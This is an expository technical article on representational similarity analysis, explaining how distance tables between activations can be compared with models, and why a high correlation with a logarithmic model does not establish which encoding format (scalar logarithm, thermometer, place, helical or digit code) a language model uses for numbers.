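# Representational similarity analysis and the limits of inferring an encoding format from distances

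## What representational similarity analysis compares

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by the distances between their internal states. A researcher presents the same stimuli to both systems, measures the distance between each system's responses to every pair of stimuli, and checks whether the two sets of distances follow the same pattern. The systems may be two brains, a brain and an artificial neural network, or two layers of one network. A hypothesis can also replace one of the systems if it predicts which stimuli should lie close together and which far apart.

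Neuroscientists introduced RSA in 2008. Researchers have since applied it to language models, and a 2026 study of Weber's law (the rule that people notice relative differences more than absolute ones) used it to examine how these models handle numbers. A language model that treats 8 and 16 differently must represent the difference in its activations, the values its units take on while it processes a text. The distances between its activations for different numbers may look logarithmic. Whether this shows that the model stores each number's logarithm as a single value depends on what information RSA keeps from the activations and what it discards.

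### The problem of matching units

Suppose one layer of a network has 4,096 units, and a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scan of someone's visual cortex measures activity in 300 small blocks of tissue, called voxels. Each system produces a list of numbers for a picture of a cat. That list, the vector of activations at one place in the system for one stimulus, is the system's representation of the cat. The two lists have different lengths, and unit 17 has no counterpart among the voxels. A direct comparison would need a mapping from units to voxels, which is difficult to find and generally requires a separate set of experimental data, as Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) note in *Representational geometry*.

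Comparing distances avoids having to match the network's units to voxels in the cortex. The distance between a layer's responses to a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog is one number, however many units the layer has, and the same is true of the cortex. Measuring the distance for every pair of pictures gives each system a table with the same rows and columns.

The idea predates brain scanners. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued for comparing the relations among internal representations with the relations among the objects represented, rather than looking for a likeness between each object and its representation. They called a match between the two sets of relations a second-order isomorphism. A representation of a square, for example, need not be square, but it should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash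 or the taste of a persimmon. Their evidence included judgments about the shapes of American states. Tversky (1979) reports that people who judged similarity from the states' names alone gave answers much like those based on outline drawings, even though the names look nothing like the outlines.

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, turned this into a procedure for brain data. They wanted to connect three branches of neuroscience that had no common units: recordings of brain activity, measurements of behaviour and computational models. To do this, they used the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a table of the distances between the representations of every pair of stimuli. They tried it on fMRI responses to pictures of objects, comparing two visual areas with computational models that ranged from simple to complex.

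Brown and Farivar (2025), in *The topology of representational geometry*, counted more than 3,300 citations of the paper that introduced RSA. A typical application is *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, which reduces scalp voltages, fMRI responses and the layers of a neural network to tables of pairwise distances for the same 24 objects. RSA can also detect differences that are missed by decoding, which tries to identify a stimulus from the activity it causes. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe an fMRI study of colour in which decoding worked best in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but the distances followed the way people perceive colours in the later area V4 and not in V1.

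Ignoring single units is convenient, but it also avoids requiring two brains to agree neuron by neuron, a comparison that would mostly fail for uninteresting reasons. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, note that the fine layout of cortical maps probably depends partly on random variation in development. They add that the computations of the worm *C. elegans* remain mysterious even with a complete wiring diagram. RSA deliberately discards the roles of individual units, but those roles are part of what someone wants to know when asking how a system encodes a number.

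### From activations to a table of distances

The researcher first chooses the stimuli and records a representation of each, then chooses one of several ways to measure the distance between representations.

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared differences across units. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it ignores their lengths. Correlation distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the vectors across units. It equals the cosine distance after subtracting each vector's mean from that vector, and it ranges from 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, through 1 for uncorrelated patterns, to 2 for perfectly anticorrelated patterns.

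These measures can disagree badly. Van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, give the case of two stimuli that barely excite a brain region. Both patterns are then mostly noise, so their correlation is close to 0 and their correlation distance is near 1, although nobody could use the recordings to tell the stimuli apart. When the stimuli are numbers, the choice of measure can determine the result on its own. Suppose a system represented each number only as a vector in one fixed direction, with a length equal to the number's logarithm. For any two numbers above 1, the Euclidean distance would be the difference between their logarithms, but the cosine distance would be zero because the vectors would point the same way.

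Noise-normalised distances give less weight to differences in directions where the measurements are noisier. The usual one is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is (x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y), where x and y are the two representations and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise across units.

Noise also inflates distances, because random shifts to two points in a space with many dimensions mostly move them further apart. If the noise is equal and independent for all stimuli, every squared distance grows by the same amount on average. Otherwise, van den Bosch and colleagues warn, even the order of the distances can change. Cross-validated distances remove the bias by multiplying the difference measured in one run by the difference measured in an independent run, so that the noise cancels on average. These values can be negative, which is why researchers use the term "dissimilarity". A language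 model produces practically the same activations each time it reads the same text, so its equivalent of noise is mostly variation between the prompts in which a number appears.

Whatever the measure, the distances go into a square table with zeros on the diagonal and the same values above it as below. For *n* stimuli, that leaves *n*(*n* − 1)/2 separate entries.

### Comparing the table with a hypothesis

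The second table in the comparison, the model RDM, represents a hypothesis. For example, a linear scale places the numbers 1, 8 and 16 at their own values, so the distance between two numbers is their difference. A base-2 logarithmic scale places them at 0, 3 and 4, so the distance depends only on their ratio.

| Pair | Linear model | Logarithmic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 and 16 | 8 | 1 |
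| 1 and 16 | 15 | 4 |

The models rank the two shorter steps differently. The step from 8 to 16 is slightly longer than the step from 1 to 8 on the linear scale, but only a third as long on the logarithmic scale. Changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every entry by the same factor, so the pattern stays the same.

The researcher then correlates the entries of the measured RDM with those of the model RDM. Pearson correlation compares the values themselves, ignoring differences in offset and scale. Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank, so only the order matters. The two model columns in the table have a Pearson correlation of about 0.68 with each other and a Spearman correlation of 0.5.

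A different choice of numbers can remove the contrast. For 1, 2 and 8, the linear distances are 1, 6 and 7, and the logarithmic distances are 1, 2 and 3. The Pearson correlation between the two sets is 0.93 and the Spearman correlation is exactly 1, so a researcher who used those three numbers and Spearman correlation could not tell the models apart.

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends using ranks for brain data because an fMRI signal may reflect the underlying neural distances nonlinearly, in which case only their order is trustworthy. But because ranks are unaffected by any order-preserving change to the distance scale, they provide only weak evidence about the scale's curvature, which is what distinguishes a linear model from a logarithmic one.

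The entries of an RDM are not independent, which complicates judging whether a correlation could be due to chance. In the study with 24 objects, the 276 distances in each table come from only 24 representations. Each object appears in 23 of the distances, so an error in measuring its representation affects all 23. In the three-number example the dependence is complete, because on a line the distance from 1 to 16 is the sum of the other two. A textbook significance test that treated the 276 distances as separate observations would greatly overstate the evidence. Adding stimuli does not make the distances independent, because the evaluation is still based on pairs, as Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*.

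The standard remedy is a permutation test. The researcher shuffles the stimulus labels of one RDM, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this many times to see what correlations arise when the labels are meaningless. Shuffling the labels rearranges whole rows and columns, so it preserves the dependence among the entries. If the real correlation exceeds nearly all of the shuffled ones, the two RDMs are probably related. Three stimuli are too few for this test because they allow only six orderings. Nili and colleagues put the minimum at seven, and their software calls for at least 20.

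The null hypothesis of this test is that the two RDMs are unrelated, so passing it is only weak evidence for any particular model. Nili and colleagues call explaining some of the variance "a very low bar" because many different models will do this. Linear and logarithmic models of number resemble each other, so a system whose distances grow steadily with numerical distance will probably pass the test against both. To show that one model fits better than another, researchers need a different test, such as repeating the comparison on random resamples of the stimuli. They also need an estimate of the noise ceiling, the highest correlation the true model could reach with data of that quality.

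### What a logarithmic match leaves open

If the logarithmic model fits best, the analysis has found a log-compressive distance structure, meaning that the distance between two numbers' representations grows more with their ratio than with their difference. The system's encoding format is how it represents a number in its activations, and many formats are possible.

The simplest is the scalar logarithm, x(*n*) = a + log(*n*) · u, where a and u are fixed vectors, so the representation moves along a straight line in proportion to the logarithm of the number. In a place code, each unit responds most to its preferred value and less to values further away, so a unit tuned to 8 responds strongly to 8 and more weakly to 6 or 11. In a thermometer code, each unit switches on once the number passes its threshold, so larger numbers switch on more units. A helical code combines a straight direction with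 one or more circles, each with a fixed period. If a circle has period 10, then 8, 18 and 28 share a position on it but differ along the straight direction. A digit code represents each digit separately, so the representations of 16 and 96 share a component for the final 6, which that of 17 lacks.

These differences affect how an experimenter would make a system behave as if it had read a larger number. If the system uses a scalar logarithm, the experimenter would push its activations along u. In a place code, they would have to reduce the activity of one group of units and increase that of another, and in a digit code they might have to change a single digit.

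The literature uses "format" in more than one sense, which can be confusing. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen write that the geometry determines a code's format "up to a translation and rotation". Rotating the activation space preserves every Euclidean distance but can spread information from one unit over hundreds. Euclidean RDMs are therefore basis-agnostic, meaning they don't show which unit or direction carries what information. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen's statement also concerns the exact distances, whereas RSA studies usually report a correlation between two RDMs, which is much less informative.

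Brown and Farivar used a simulation to show that distances can correlate strongly between two shapes with different structures. They took 1,000 points from the surface of a torus, or ring doughnut, flattened them into a two-dimensional ring, and compared the distances between points before and after. The Spearman correlation was 0.986, although a torus has two independent circular directions and a ring has only one. Helical codes can also differ from one another in their number of circles.

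In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) distinguish a response that carries information about a feature from one that later processing uses. RSA requires only that the response carry information. Van den Bosch and colleagues state that researchers can compare tables of activity whether or not the system represents the stimuli in any meaningful way.

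A scalar logarithm would produce Euclidean distances that match the logarithmic model. If place, thermometer, helical or digit codes can match it about as well, we cannot tell from the match alone which code a language model uses.

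## What a table of distances determines mathematically

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen remark that the geometry fixes a code except for its position and orientation. Their remark relies on a theorem about exact Euclidean distances, which RSA seldom uses. Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation and cosine distance each discard part of the information in those distances, and the choice among them changes which codes a researcher can rule out.

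### Exact distances fix all but position and orientation

Take the representation of one stimulus, x₀, as a starting point, and let xⱼ and xₖ be the representations of two others. Then

‖xⱼ − x₀‖² + ‖xₖ − x₀‖² − ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖² = 2 (xⱼ − x₀) · (xₖ − x₀)

The left side contains only distances. The right side is twice the inner product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates), which depends on their lengths and the angle between them. A Euclidean RDM therefore determines every length and angle measured from x₀.

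This identity is the core of a theorem by Isaac Schoenberg. *A panorama of positivity* (Belton, Guillot and colleagues, 2018) proves a version that also covers dimension. The rank of the table of inner products (the number of independent rows) equals the number of dimensions the points span, so an exact RDM determines whether the representations lie on a line, in a plane or in a higher-dimensional space.

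Researchers usually measure from the mean of all the representations instead of from one stimulus. To get the centred inner product of stimuli j and k, they take the squared distance between them, subtract the means of row j and column k in the table of squared distances, add back the mean of the whole table, and multiply by −½. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (2016) adopts this convention because distances do not determine where the points are located as a group.

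The other half of the proof shows that two systems with equal inner products differ only by a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Suppose two systems have the same centred table, and a map sends each centred representation xⱼ in the first system to its partner yⱼ in the second, and each weighted sum of the xⱼ to the same weighted sum of the yⱼ. The squared length of a weighted sum with weights cⱼ is the sum of cⱼcₖ(xⱼ · xₖ) over all pairs, which depends only on the weights and inner products, so the map preserves length. A linear map that preserves every length is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. If one system has 4,096 units and the other 300, adding zeros to the 300-unit vectors gives both systems the same number of dimensions.

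The theorem limits what an RDM can reveal about single neurons. A neuron's tuning curve gives its average response to each value of a stimulus. In *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021), Kriegeskorte and Wei explain that a population's tuning curves determine its geometry, because together they give the representation of every stimulus. For example, if two neurons respond sinusoidally to the orientation of an edge, a quarter of a cycle out of phase, their joint response traces a circle as the edge turns. But the geometry does not determine the tuning curves. Rotating the space replaces each neuron's curve with a weighted sum of the original curves, without changing any distances. Kriegeskorte and Wei show an example in which such a transformation turns a population with bell-shaped curves into one with quite different curves and the same RDM.

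The same holds for a scalar logarithm encoded along a direction u in a layer of 4,096 units. The RDM is the same whether u coincides with a single unit, which carries the logarithm while the other 4,095 stay constant, or runs equally through all the units, each of which then changes by 1/64 as much as the single unit would.

Exact distances distinguish some of the formats listed in the previous section. A scalar logarithmic code places numbers along a straight line, whereas a place code places them along a curve. No rotation can straighten a curve, so the two codes have different exact RDMs. But the distances do not determine whether any single unit has a preferred number, because rotating a place code preserves every distance and may leave no such unit.

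### A perfect logarithmic match implies a straight line

Suppose the Euclidean distance between the representations of any two numbers a and b is exactly |log a − log b|. For three numbers in increasing order, the distance from the first to the third then equals the sum of the two shorter distances. In Euclidean space, this happens only if the middle point lies on the straight segment between the other two. The same is true of any three of the numbers, so all the points lie on one line, spaced according to the numbers' logarithms.

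Schoenberg's theorem gives the same answer. With the number 1 as the origin, the inner product for a and b is log a · log b. A table of these products has rank 1, so the points span one dimension. An exact match would therefore establish a scalar logarithm from distances alone, leaving only its offset and direction unknown. This is a strong result in RSA's favour, and it needs no assumption about units or architecture.

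The usual measures of fit do not support the inference. Pearson correlation allows an intercept: if every distance between different numbers equals c + |log a − log b|, with c above zero, the correlation with the logarithmic model is exactly 1. Yet no three points lie in line, because the two shorter steps now add up to c more than the long one. Such points exist in ordinary Euclidean space. The squared distance expands to

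c² + 2c |log a − log b| + |log a − log b|²

and squared distances add when separate groups of dimensions carry the parts. The last term comes from a scalar logarithm. The middle term comes from a thermometer code whose thresholds sit at even intervals on a logarithmic scale, because the squared distance in such a code is proportional to the number of thresholds between the two numbers. The c² comes from giving each number a private dimension that no other number uses. The scalar logarithm can be a small part of the whole: with base-2 logarithms and c = 10, it supplies 16 of the 196 units of squared distance between 1 and 16.

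Distances can also nearly add up while the points sit noticeably off a line. If two consecutive steps of length 1 end 1.98 from where they began, instead of 2, the long distance is only 1% short, but the middle point is 0.14 off the line between the ends, a seventh of a step. A correlation averages over all pairs and does not test whether the distances add up. A researcher can test directly whether the points lie on a line by comparing each long Euclidean distance with the sum of the steps it spans, without fitting an intercept.

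The conclusion reverses for cosine distance, which is half the squared Euclidean distance between two vectors after each has been scaled to length 1. If cosine distances match the logarithmic model exactly, then for any three numbers, the squared distance between the scaled vectors of the smallest and largest equals the sum of their squared distances to the middle one. By the converse of Pythagoras' theorem, the three scaled vectors form a right-angled triangle. A thermometer code has this property if its units jump from −1 to +1 at thresholds evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, because all its vectors have the same length and the cosine distance between two numbers is twice the share of thresholds that lie between them. A perfect logarithmic match in cosine distance would therefore be evidence for a thermometer code, or some rotation of one, and against a straight line in the scaled vectors.

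Spearman correlation cannot distinguish the straight line from the right-angled thermometer code, because taking the square root of every distance leaves the ranks unchanged. Both have a rank correlation of exactly 1 with the logarithmic model.

### Distances that depend only on a ratio

A weaker hypothesis would be that the distance between two numbers depends only on their ratio, by an unspecified formula. The distance from 2 to 4 would then equal the distance from 50 to 100, but the distance from 2 to 8 need not be twice the distance from 2 to 4. With t = log *n*, this means that the distance between two points depends only on the difference between their values of t.

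Mathematicians have a complete list of the continuous curves with this property, which they call screw lines. Von Neumann and Schoenberg (1941), in *Fourier integrals and metric geometry*, proved that a distance φ(t) between points t apart on the scale is possible if and only if

φ(t)² = ∫ sin²(tu)/u² dμ(u)

where u runs over frequencies from zero upwards and μ assigns each frequency a weight that cannot be negative. The formula has a simple meaning. For one frequency, sin²(tu) is proportional to the squared straight-line distance between two points on a circle. As u approaches zero, the circle's period becomes infinite and sin²(tu)/u² approaches t², the squared distance along a straight line. Every screw line is therefore a mixture of circles and, in some cases, a straight direction.

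Suzuki (2023), in *Analytic theories around the simplest screw*, uses the ordinary helix (cos t, sin t, t) as the standard example. The squared distance between its points at t and s is 2(1 − cos(t − s)) + (t − s)², which depends only on t − s.

Suppose the distance between any two points on a curve depends only on the difference between their values of t. In a space with finitely many dimensions, the curve must then be a straight line, a circle or a combination of lines and circles, such as a helix. Tingley (1985) proves this in *Metric Transformations of the Real Line* using rigid motions. Adding a constant to t moves the curve along itself without changing any distance, and any such family of motions splits into rotations in separate planes and a shift along the remaining directions. Tingley also shows that the result holds for a curve defined only on an interval, so it can be applied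 to experiments on numbers, which always cover a finite range.

These circles repeat on the logarithmic scale, so one that completes a turn with each tenfold increase puts 8, 80 and 800 at the same position. The helical code in the previous section puts 8, 18 and 28 at the same position on its circle, so its distances depend partly on differences and break the ratio rule. If distances depended exactly on ratios, they would rule out that circle but still allow a straight line or a helix on the logarithmic scale.

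With infinitely many dimensions, the curve can bend at every scale. *Random Walks in the High-Dimensional Limit I* (2022) describes the Wiener spiral, introduced by the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, on which the distance between the points at s and t is √|t − s|. The point at t is a step function equal to 1 up to t and 0 afterwards, which is a thermometer code with a continuum of thresholds. Any two steps along the curve that do not overlap are at right angles. *A Brownian quasi-helix in R^4, built from an automatic sequence* (2007) notes that any three points on the curve therefore form a right-angled triangle. The curve is also infinitely long. If a unit interval is divided into N equal parts, each step along the curve is 1/√N long, so the steps total √N, which grows without limit as N increases.

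A real layer has finitely many units, so it cannot contain a true Wiener spiral, but thousands of dimensions are enough for a close approximation. A continuous family of curves connects the spiral to the line. Another theorem of Schoenberg's, which Belton and colleagues reproduce, implies that |log a − log b| raised to any power between 0 and 1 is a possible Euclidean distance. A power of ½ gives the spiral, and the line is the limit as the power approaches 1.

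Place codes can satisfy the ratio rule too. Kar and Karnick (2013), in *On Translation Invariant Kernels and Screw Functions*, show that if inner products depend only on the difference between two values, so do distances. If a place code's preferred numbers are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and its tuning curves have equal width on that scale, the overlap between two responses, and therefore their distance, depends only on the ratio of the numbers (except near the ends of the range). The distance stops growing once the responses no longer overlap. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe the same saturation for narrow tuning to orientation, where responses to edges 30 degrees apart may be as distant as responses to edges 90 degrees apart. Distances along a straight line keep growing, so the way distance grows with the ratio provides evidence about the format that the ratio rule alone does not.

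### What the order of the distances fixes

On a continuum, the ranks of distances can distinguish a logarithmic scale from a square-root scale, even though they cannot distinguish a line from a Wiener spiral. Suppose two scales, f and g, put all differences in the same order. Then they agree on which differences are equal, so the point halfway between two others on f is also halfway between them on g. Repeating the argument fixes the quarters, the eighths and so on. The two scales can therefore differ only by a shift, a stretch and possibly a reversal of direction.

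Economists needed this result to measure preferences. Suppes and Winet's *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* gives conditions under which an ordering of utility differences, or how strongly someone prefers one option to another, yields a utility scale that is unique up to a linear transformation.

The midpoint between 1 and 100 is 50.5 on a linear scale, about 30 on a square-root scale and 10 on a logarithmic scale. The number 20 is therefore closer to 1 on the first two scales and closer to 100 on the logarithmic one. If a system's distances always increase with |f(a) − f(b)|, for some scale f, then a complete ordering of the distances identifies f, whatever the form of that increase. Ranks could in principle show that the scale is logarithmic without showing whether the code is a straight line, a thermometer or something else.

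With finitely many stimuli, comparisons do not fix the scale exactly, because the points can move slightly without changing any comparison. Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, bounded this movement for points on a line between 0 and 1, using only comparisons of the form "is j or k closer to i?". Let α be the greatest distance from any place in the interval to the nearest point. If a second set of points agrees on every comparison, then after a suitable shift and stretch each of its points lies within 2α(log₂(1/α) + 3/2) of the corresponding point in the first set. For 101 evenly spaced points, α is 0.005 and the bound is about 0.09 of the range. Their proof follows the halving argument above, with a small error at each step because there may be no point exactly at the midpoint.

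The method fails when there are large gaps between stimuli. Ellenberg and Jain give the example of two tight clusters, one around 0 and one around 1. Moving the second cluster 1,000 units further away changes none of the comparisons, because every point was already closer to the points in its own cluster than to those in the other. A study that used only the numbers 1 to 9 and 1,001 to 1,009 on a linear scale would have the same problem. Even consecutive integers from 1 to 100 are unevenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 to 2 takes up 15% of the range.

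These results limit what we can conclude when many smooth, compressive scales score about as well as the logarithm in RSA. The scores are similar because RSA averages over a finite set of pairs. Two scales may rank most pairs the same way and differ on a few, which have little effect on a correlation. No theorem makes the scales equivalent, so a denser set of stimuli, or one chosen for the pairs on which the models' predictions differ, can separate them if the measurements are precise enough.

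Similar results hold for points that fill a region of a plane or a higher-dimensional space. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal and External Unfolding* (2023) credits Shepard, who imagined a continuum of stimuli, with the first important step beyond one dimension, and Matthäus Kleindessner and Ulrike von Luxburg with extending it decades later to growing finite samples. Arias-Castro, in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (2015), then derived rates at which the reconstruction improves. At best, the points can be recovered up to a similarity transformation, which combines a shift, a rotation or reflection and a change of overall size. For unit vectors, the case relevant to cosine similarity, *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) points out that orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections) always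 preserve the ordering of distances.

All these reconstructions assume a fixed number of dimensions, which researchers do not know in advance for a language model. Without that assumption, ranks constrain very little. If n points are all the same distance from each other, which takes n − 1 dimensions, small adjustments can put the distances in any order. *Fast Stochastic Ordinal Embedding with Variance Reduction and Adaptive Step Size* (2019) states that n − 2 dimensions are enough. For 20 numbers, that is 18 dimensions, and a layer of a language model has thousands.

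Some methods deliberately discard even more information. In *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) set every distance below a lower threshold to 0 and every distance above an upper threshold to 1. They argue that very small distances mostly reflect noise, and that large ones may vary between individuals without affecting what a brain region does. When the two thresholds are equal, only a graph of which stimuli are neighbours remains. This may help to match brain areas across people, but it discards evidence about curvature. An analysis that keeps only the topology, meaning the way the points connect, cannot distinguish a linear scale from a logarithmic one.

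### Distance along the curve

When a code bends, the straight-line distance between two points cuts across the curve and may say little about the scale along it. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, asked when cosine similarity nevertheless reflects a feature's own geometry. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the years of a century with the number of years between any two. Their result needs two conditions:

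- **Continuous correspondence.** Each value has its own direction in activation space, and the direction changes continuously with the value.
- **Local agreement.** For values close together, the cosine similarity of their directions is a smooth function g of the squared distance between the values, and it falls as that distance grows from zero.

Under these conditions, the length of any path along the curve of representations is √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the matching path through the feature's values, where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. This holds because the squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. When two values are a small distance d apart, this squared distance is approximately −2g′(0)d², so each short step along the curve is proportional to the matching step between values. Adding up the steps gives the full length. The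 result holds even if the straight-line distances between widely separated points on the curve are badly distorted.

The smoothness condition excludes some curves, such as the Wiener spiral, on which the squared distance grows in proportion to d instead of d². There, g has an infinite slope at zero, so the theorem does not apply. A thermometer code with many sharp thresholds approaches this case.

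Modell and colleagues tested the idea on representations of the years 1900 to 1999 in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into features of which only a few are active at once, had isolated the part of the activations that represents years. The years formed a curve that bent through several dimensions. To estimate the distance between two points along the curve, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and added up the lengths of the links on the shortest route.

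The years appeared along the curve in almost perfect order, with a Spearman correlation above 0.99 between year and position. But recent years were farther apart on the curve, so the distances did not fit a linear scale. Modell and colleagues then tried log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, and the Pearson correlation between distances on this scale and distances along the curve was 0.99. The order of the years is the same on both scales, so the Spearman correlation could not distinguish between them.

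They chose the logarithmic scale after the linear one had failed, so the 0.99 is less impressive than it would be if they had predicted the scale in advance. The scale is also logarithmic in the number of years before 2019, not in the year number itself, such as 1950. Still, the example shows that a logarithmic scale can occur without a scalar logarithm, because the spacing along the curve was close to logarithmic but the curve was not straight.

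### Probes and the loss of the basis

A linear probe is a linear function fitted to predict a quantity from activations. Although the probe uses the activations themselves, when it is fitted with ridge regression, the usual method, the quality of its predictions depends on the same information as the RDM and so does not recover what the RDM loses.

Ridge regression chooses weights w and an intercept b to minimise

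Σ (yᵢ − b − w · xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the quantity to read, such as log *n*, xᵢ is the representation, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. After centring, the best w is always a weighted sum of the training representations. Any part of w at right angles to all of them would raise the penalty without changing a single training prediction. The prediction for a new stimulus is therefore a weighted sum of its inner products with the training stimuli. The weights in that sum are (K + λI)⁻¹(y − ȳ), where K is the centred table of inner products, I is the identity matrix and ȳ is the mean of y.

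Euclidean distances determine the centred inner products between stimuli. A researcher with an exact RDM of these distances, covering both the training and the test stimuli, could therefore calculate every prediction of a linear probe that penalises squared weights, without seeing any activations. Rotating the activation space rotates the probe's weight vector but doesn't change its predictions, so its accuracy doesn't depend on the basis. The result would depend on the basis if the researcher first rescaled every unit to the same variance, or penalised the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares.

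Unlike an RDM, a probe provides a direction in the model's activation space, its weight vector, so an experimenter can push the activations along it. But the distances contain much more than any one probe reads. A probe for log *n* can succeed on a curve that bends in many other directions, and another probe may read *n* itself from the same curve. Modell and colleagues suggest that the curves may bend because this lets later layers read different functions of a value. A gentle arc is enough to read the value linearly, but reading every polynomial of it up to degree p requires a curve that spreads through p + 2 dimensions.

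Losing the basis matters little when measuring how well a system separates stimuli. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that the geometry determines how well any distinction can be decoded, if the noise has the same strength in all directions and does not depend on the stimulus. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) point out in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* that the next layer of a network can also compensate for a rotation by rotating its own weights.

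Distances do not determine the basis, which matters when the question concerns particular units or directions, such as which learned feature of a sparse autoencoder responds to a number. If one RDM covers quantities of apples and another covers prices, comparing them cannot show whether the model uses the same direction for both. The basis also matters wherever a network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, because rotating the activations before that step generally changes the result by more than a rotation.

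Some changes to a code alter its RDM but leave the code equally useful. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth give the example of four artificial neurons that represent a position on a circle. Each neuron responds to half the circle, and their preferred positions are 90 degrees apart. Turning all four preferences by the same angle changes the distances between representations, but a linear readout can still recover the position equally well if it adjusts. For four test positions, also 90 degrees apart, one alignment puts the representations at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and turning the preferences by 45 degrees puts them at the corners of a square. The effect shrinks roughly with the square of the number of neurons if their tuning stays equally wide. It can persist in trained networks because training sometimes makes many neurons respond alike or silences all but four.

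## How different scales and codes produce the same logarithmic pattern

If the Euclidean distances between representations matched the logarithmic model exactly, the representations would lie on a straight line. A high correlation with the model does not guarantee this. Many other scales and codes can also produce a high correlation, as the numbers 1, 10, 100 and 1000 illustrate. These numbers sit at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Of their six pairs, the model therefore predicts a distance of 1 for the three that are a factor of 10 apart, 2 for the two that are a factor of 100 apart, and 3 for 1 and 1000.

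The table lists the Euclidean distances for ten codes, followed by their correlations with the logarithmic model. Correlations don't depend on the overall size of the distances, so each row uses the distance between 1 and 10 as its unit.

| Code | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1000 | 1–100 | 10–1000 | 1–1000 | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar logarithm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
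| Line, n^0.1 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.58 | 2.26 | 2.84 | 3.84 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Line, cube root | 1 | 2.15 | 4.64 | 3.15 | 6.80 | 7.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Line, square root | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | 4.16 | 13.16 | 14.16 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Line, linear | 1 | 10 | 100 | 11 | 110 | 111 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Thermometer code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1 | 0.997 |
| Place code, one decade wide | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 2.01 | 1 | 0.98 |
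| Digit code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Helix, one turn per two decades | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 2.07 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Helix, one turn per decade | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

### Changing the scale

The rows marked "line" share a format and differ only in scale. Each number n is at position n^b on a straight line. The Stevens exponent b is 1 for a linear scale, ½ for a square root and ⅓ for a cube root. *Role of Lateral Inhibition on Visual Number Sense* compares these three scales and the logarithm as descriptions of how units in a simulated network respond to number.

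Write r for 10^b. The four numbers then sit at 1, r, r² and r³. Dividing every distance by r − 1, the distance from 1 to 10, leaves

- 1, r and r² for the three pairs one decade apart,
- r + 1 and r² + r for the two pairs two decades apart,
- r² + r + 1 for 1 and 1000.

As b approaches 0, r approaches 1 and the six distances approach 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, which is the logarithmic pattern. For any r above 1, the two shortest distances are 1 and r, and the two longest are r² + r and r² + r + 1. Only the order of the middle two, r² and r + 1, can change. They are equal when r is the golden ratio, about 1.618. Since r = 10^b, their order changes at b = log₁₀ 1.618, or about 0.209.

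If r is 10 raised to the exponent and the distance from 1 to 10 is the unit, the distance from 100 to 1000 is r² and the distance from 1 to 100 is r + 1. The ranks therefore depend on the exponent only through whether 100 lies closer to 1 or to 1000. Every exponent above 0.209 gives a Spearman correlation of 0.77 with the logarithmic model. This includes the cube root, the square root, the linear scale, and even n² and n¹⁰, which stretch the differences between large numbers instead of compressing them.

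Every positive exponent below 0.209 gives 0.93. This is the highest score possible for six distances that all differ, because the logarithmic model predicts three tied distances of 1 and two tied distances of 2. Measured distances are almost never exactly equal, so real activations could not score above 0.93 on these four numbers even if the underlying code were a perfect scalar logarithm.

Pearson correlation separates the scales better because it falls steadily as the exponent rises. It is 0.97 at b = 0.1, 0.89 at the golden-ratio threshold, 0.67 for the square root and 0.51 for the linear scale. For very large exponents it levels off near 0.45.

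The ties can also make Spearman correlation favour the wrong model. Suppose the true scale is n^0.1, which is close to logarithmic. Its six distances are in the same order as those of the linear model except for one swap, so its Spearman correlation with the linear model is 0.94. Its correlation with the logarithmic model is only 0.93. A researcher who relied on ranks would conclude that the scale was linear, even though the Pearson correlations clearly favour the logarithmic model (0.97, compared with 0.70 for the linear one).

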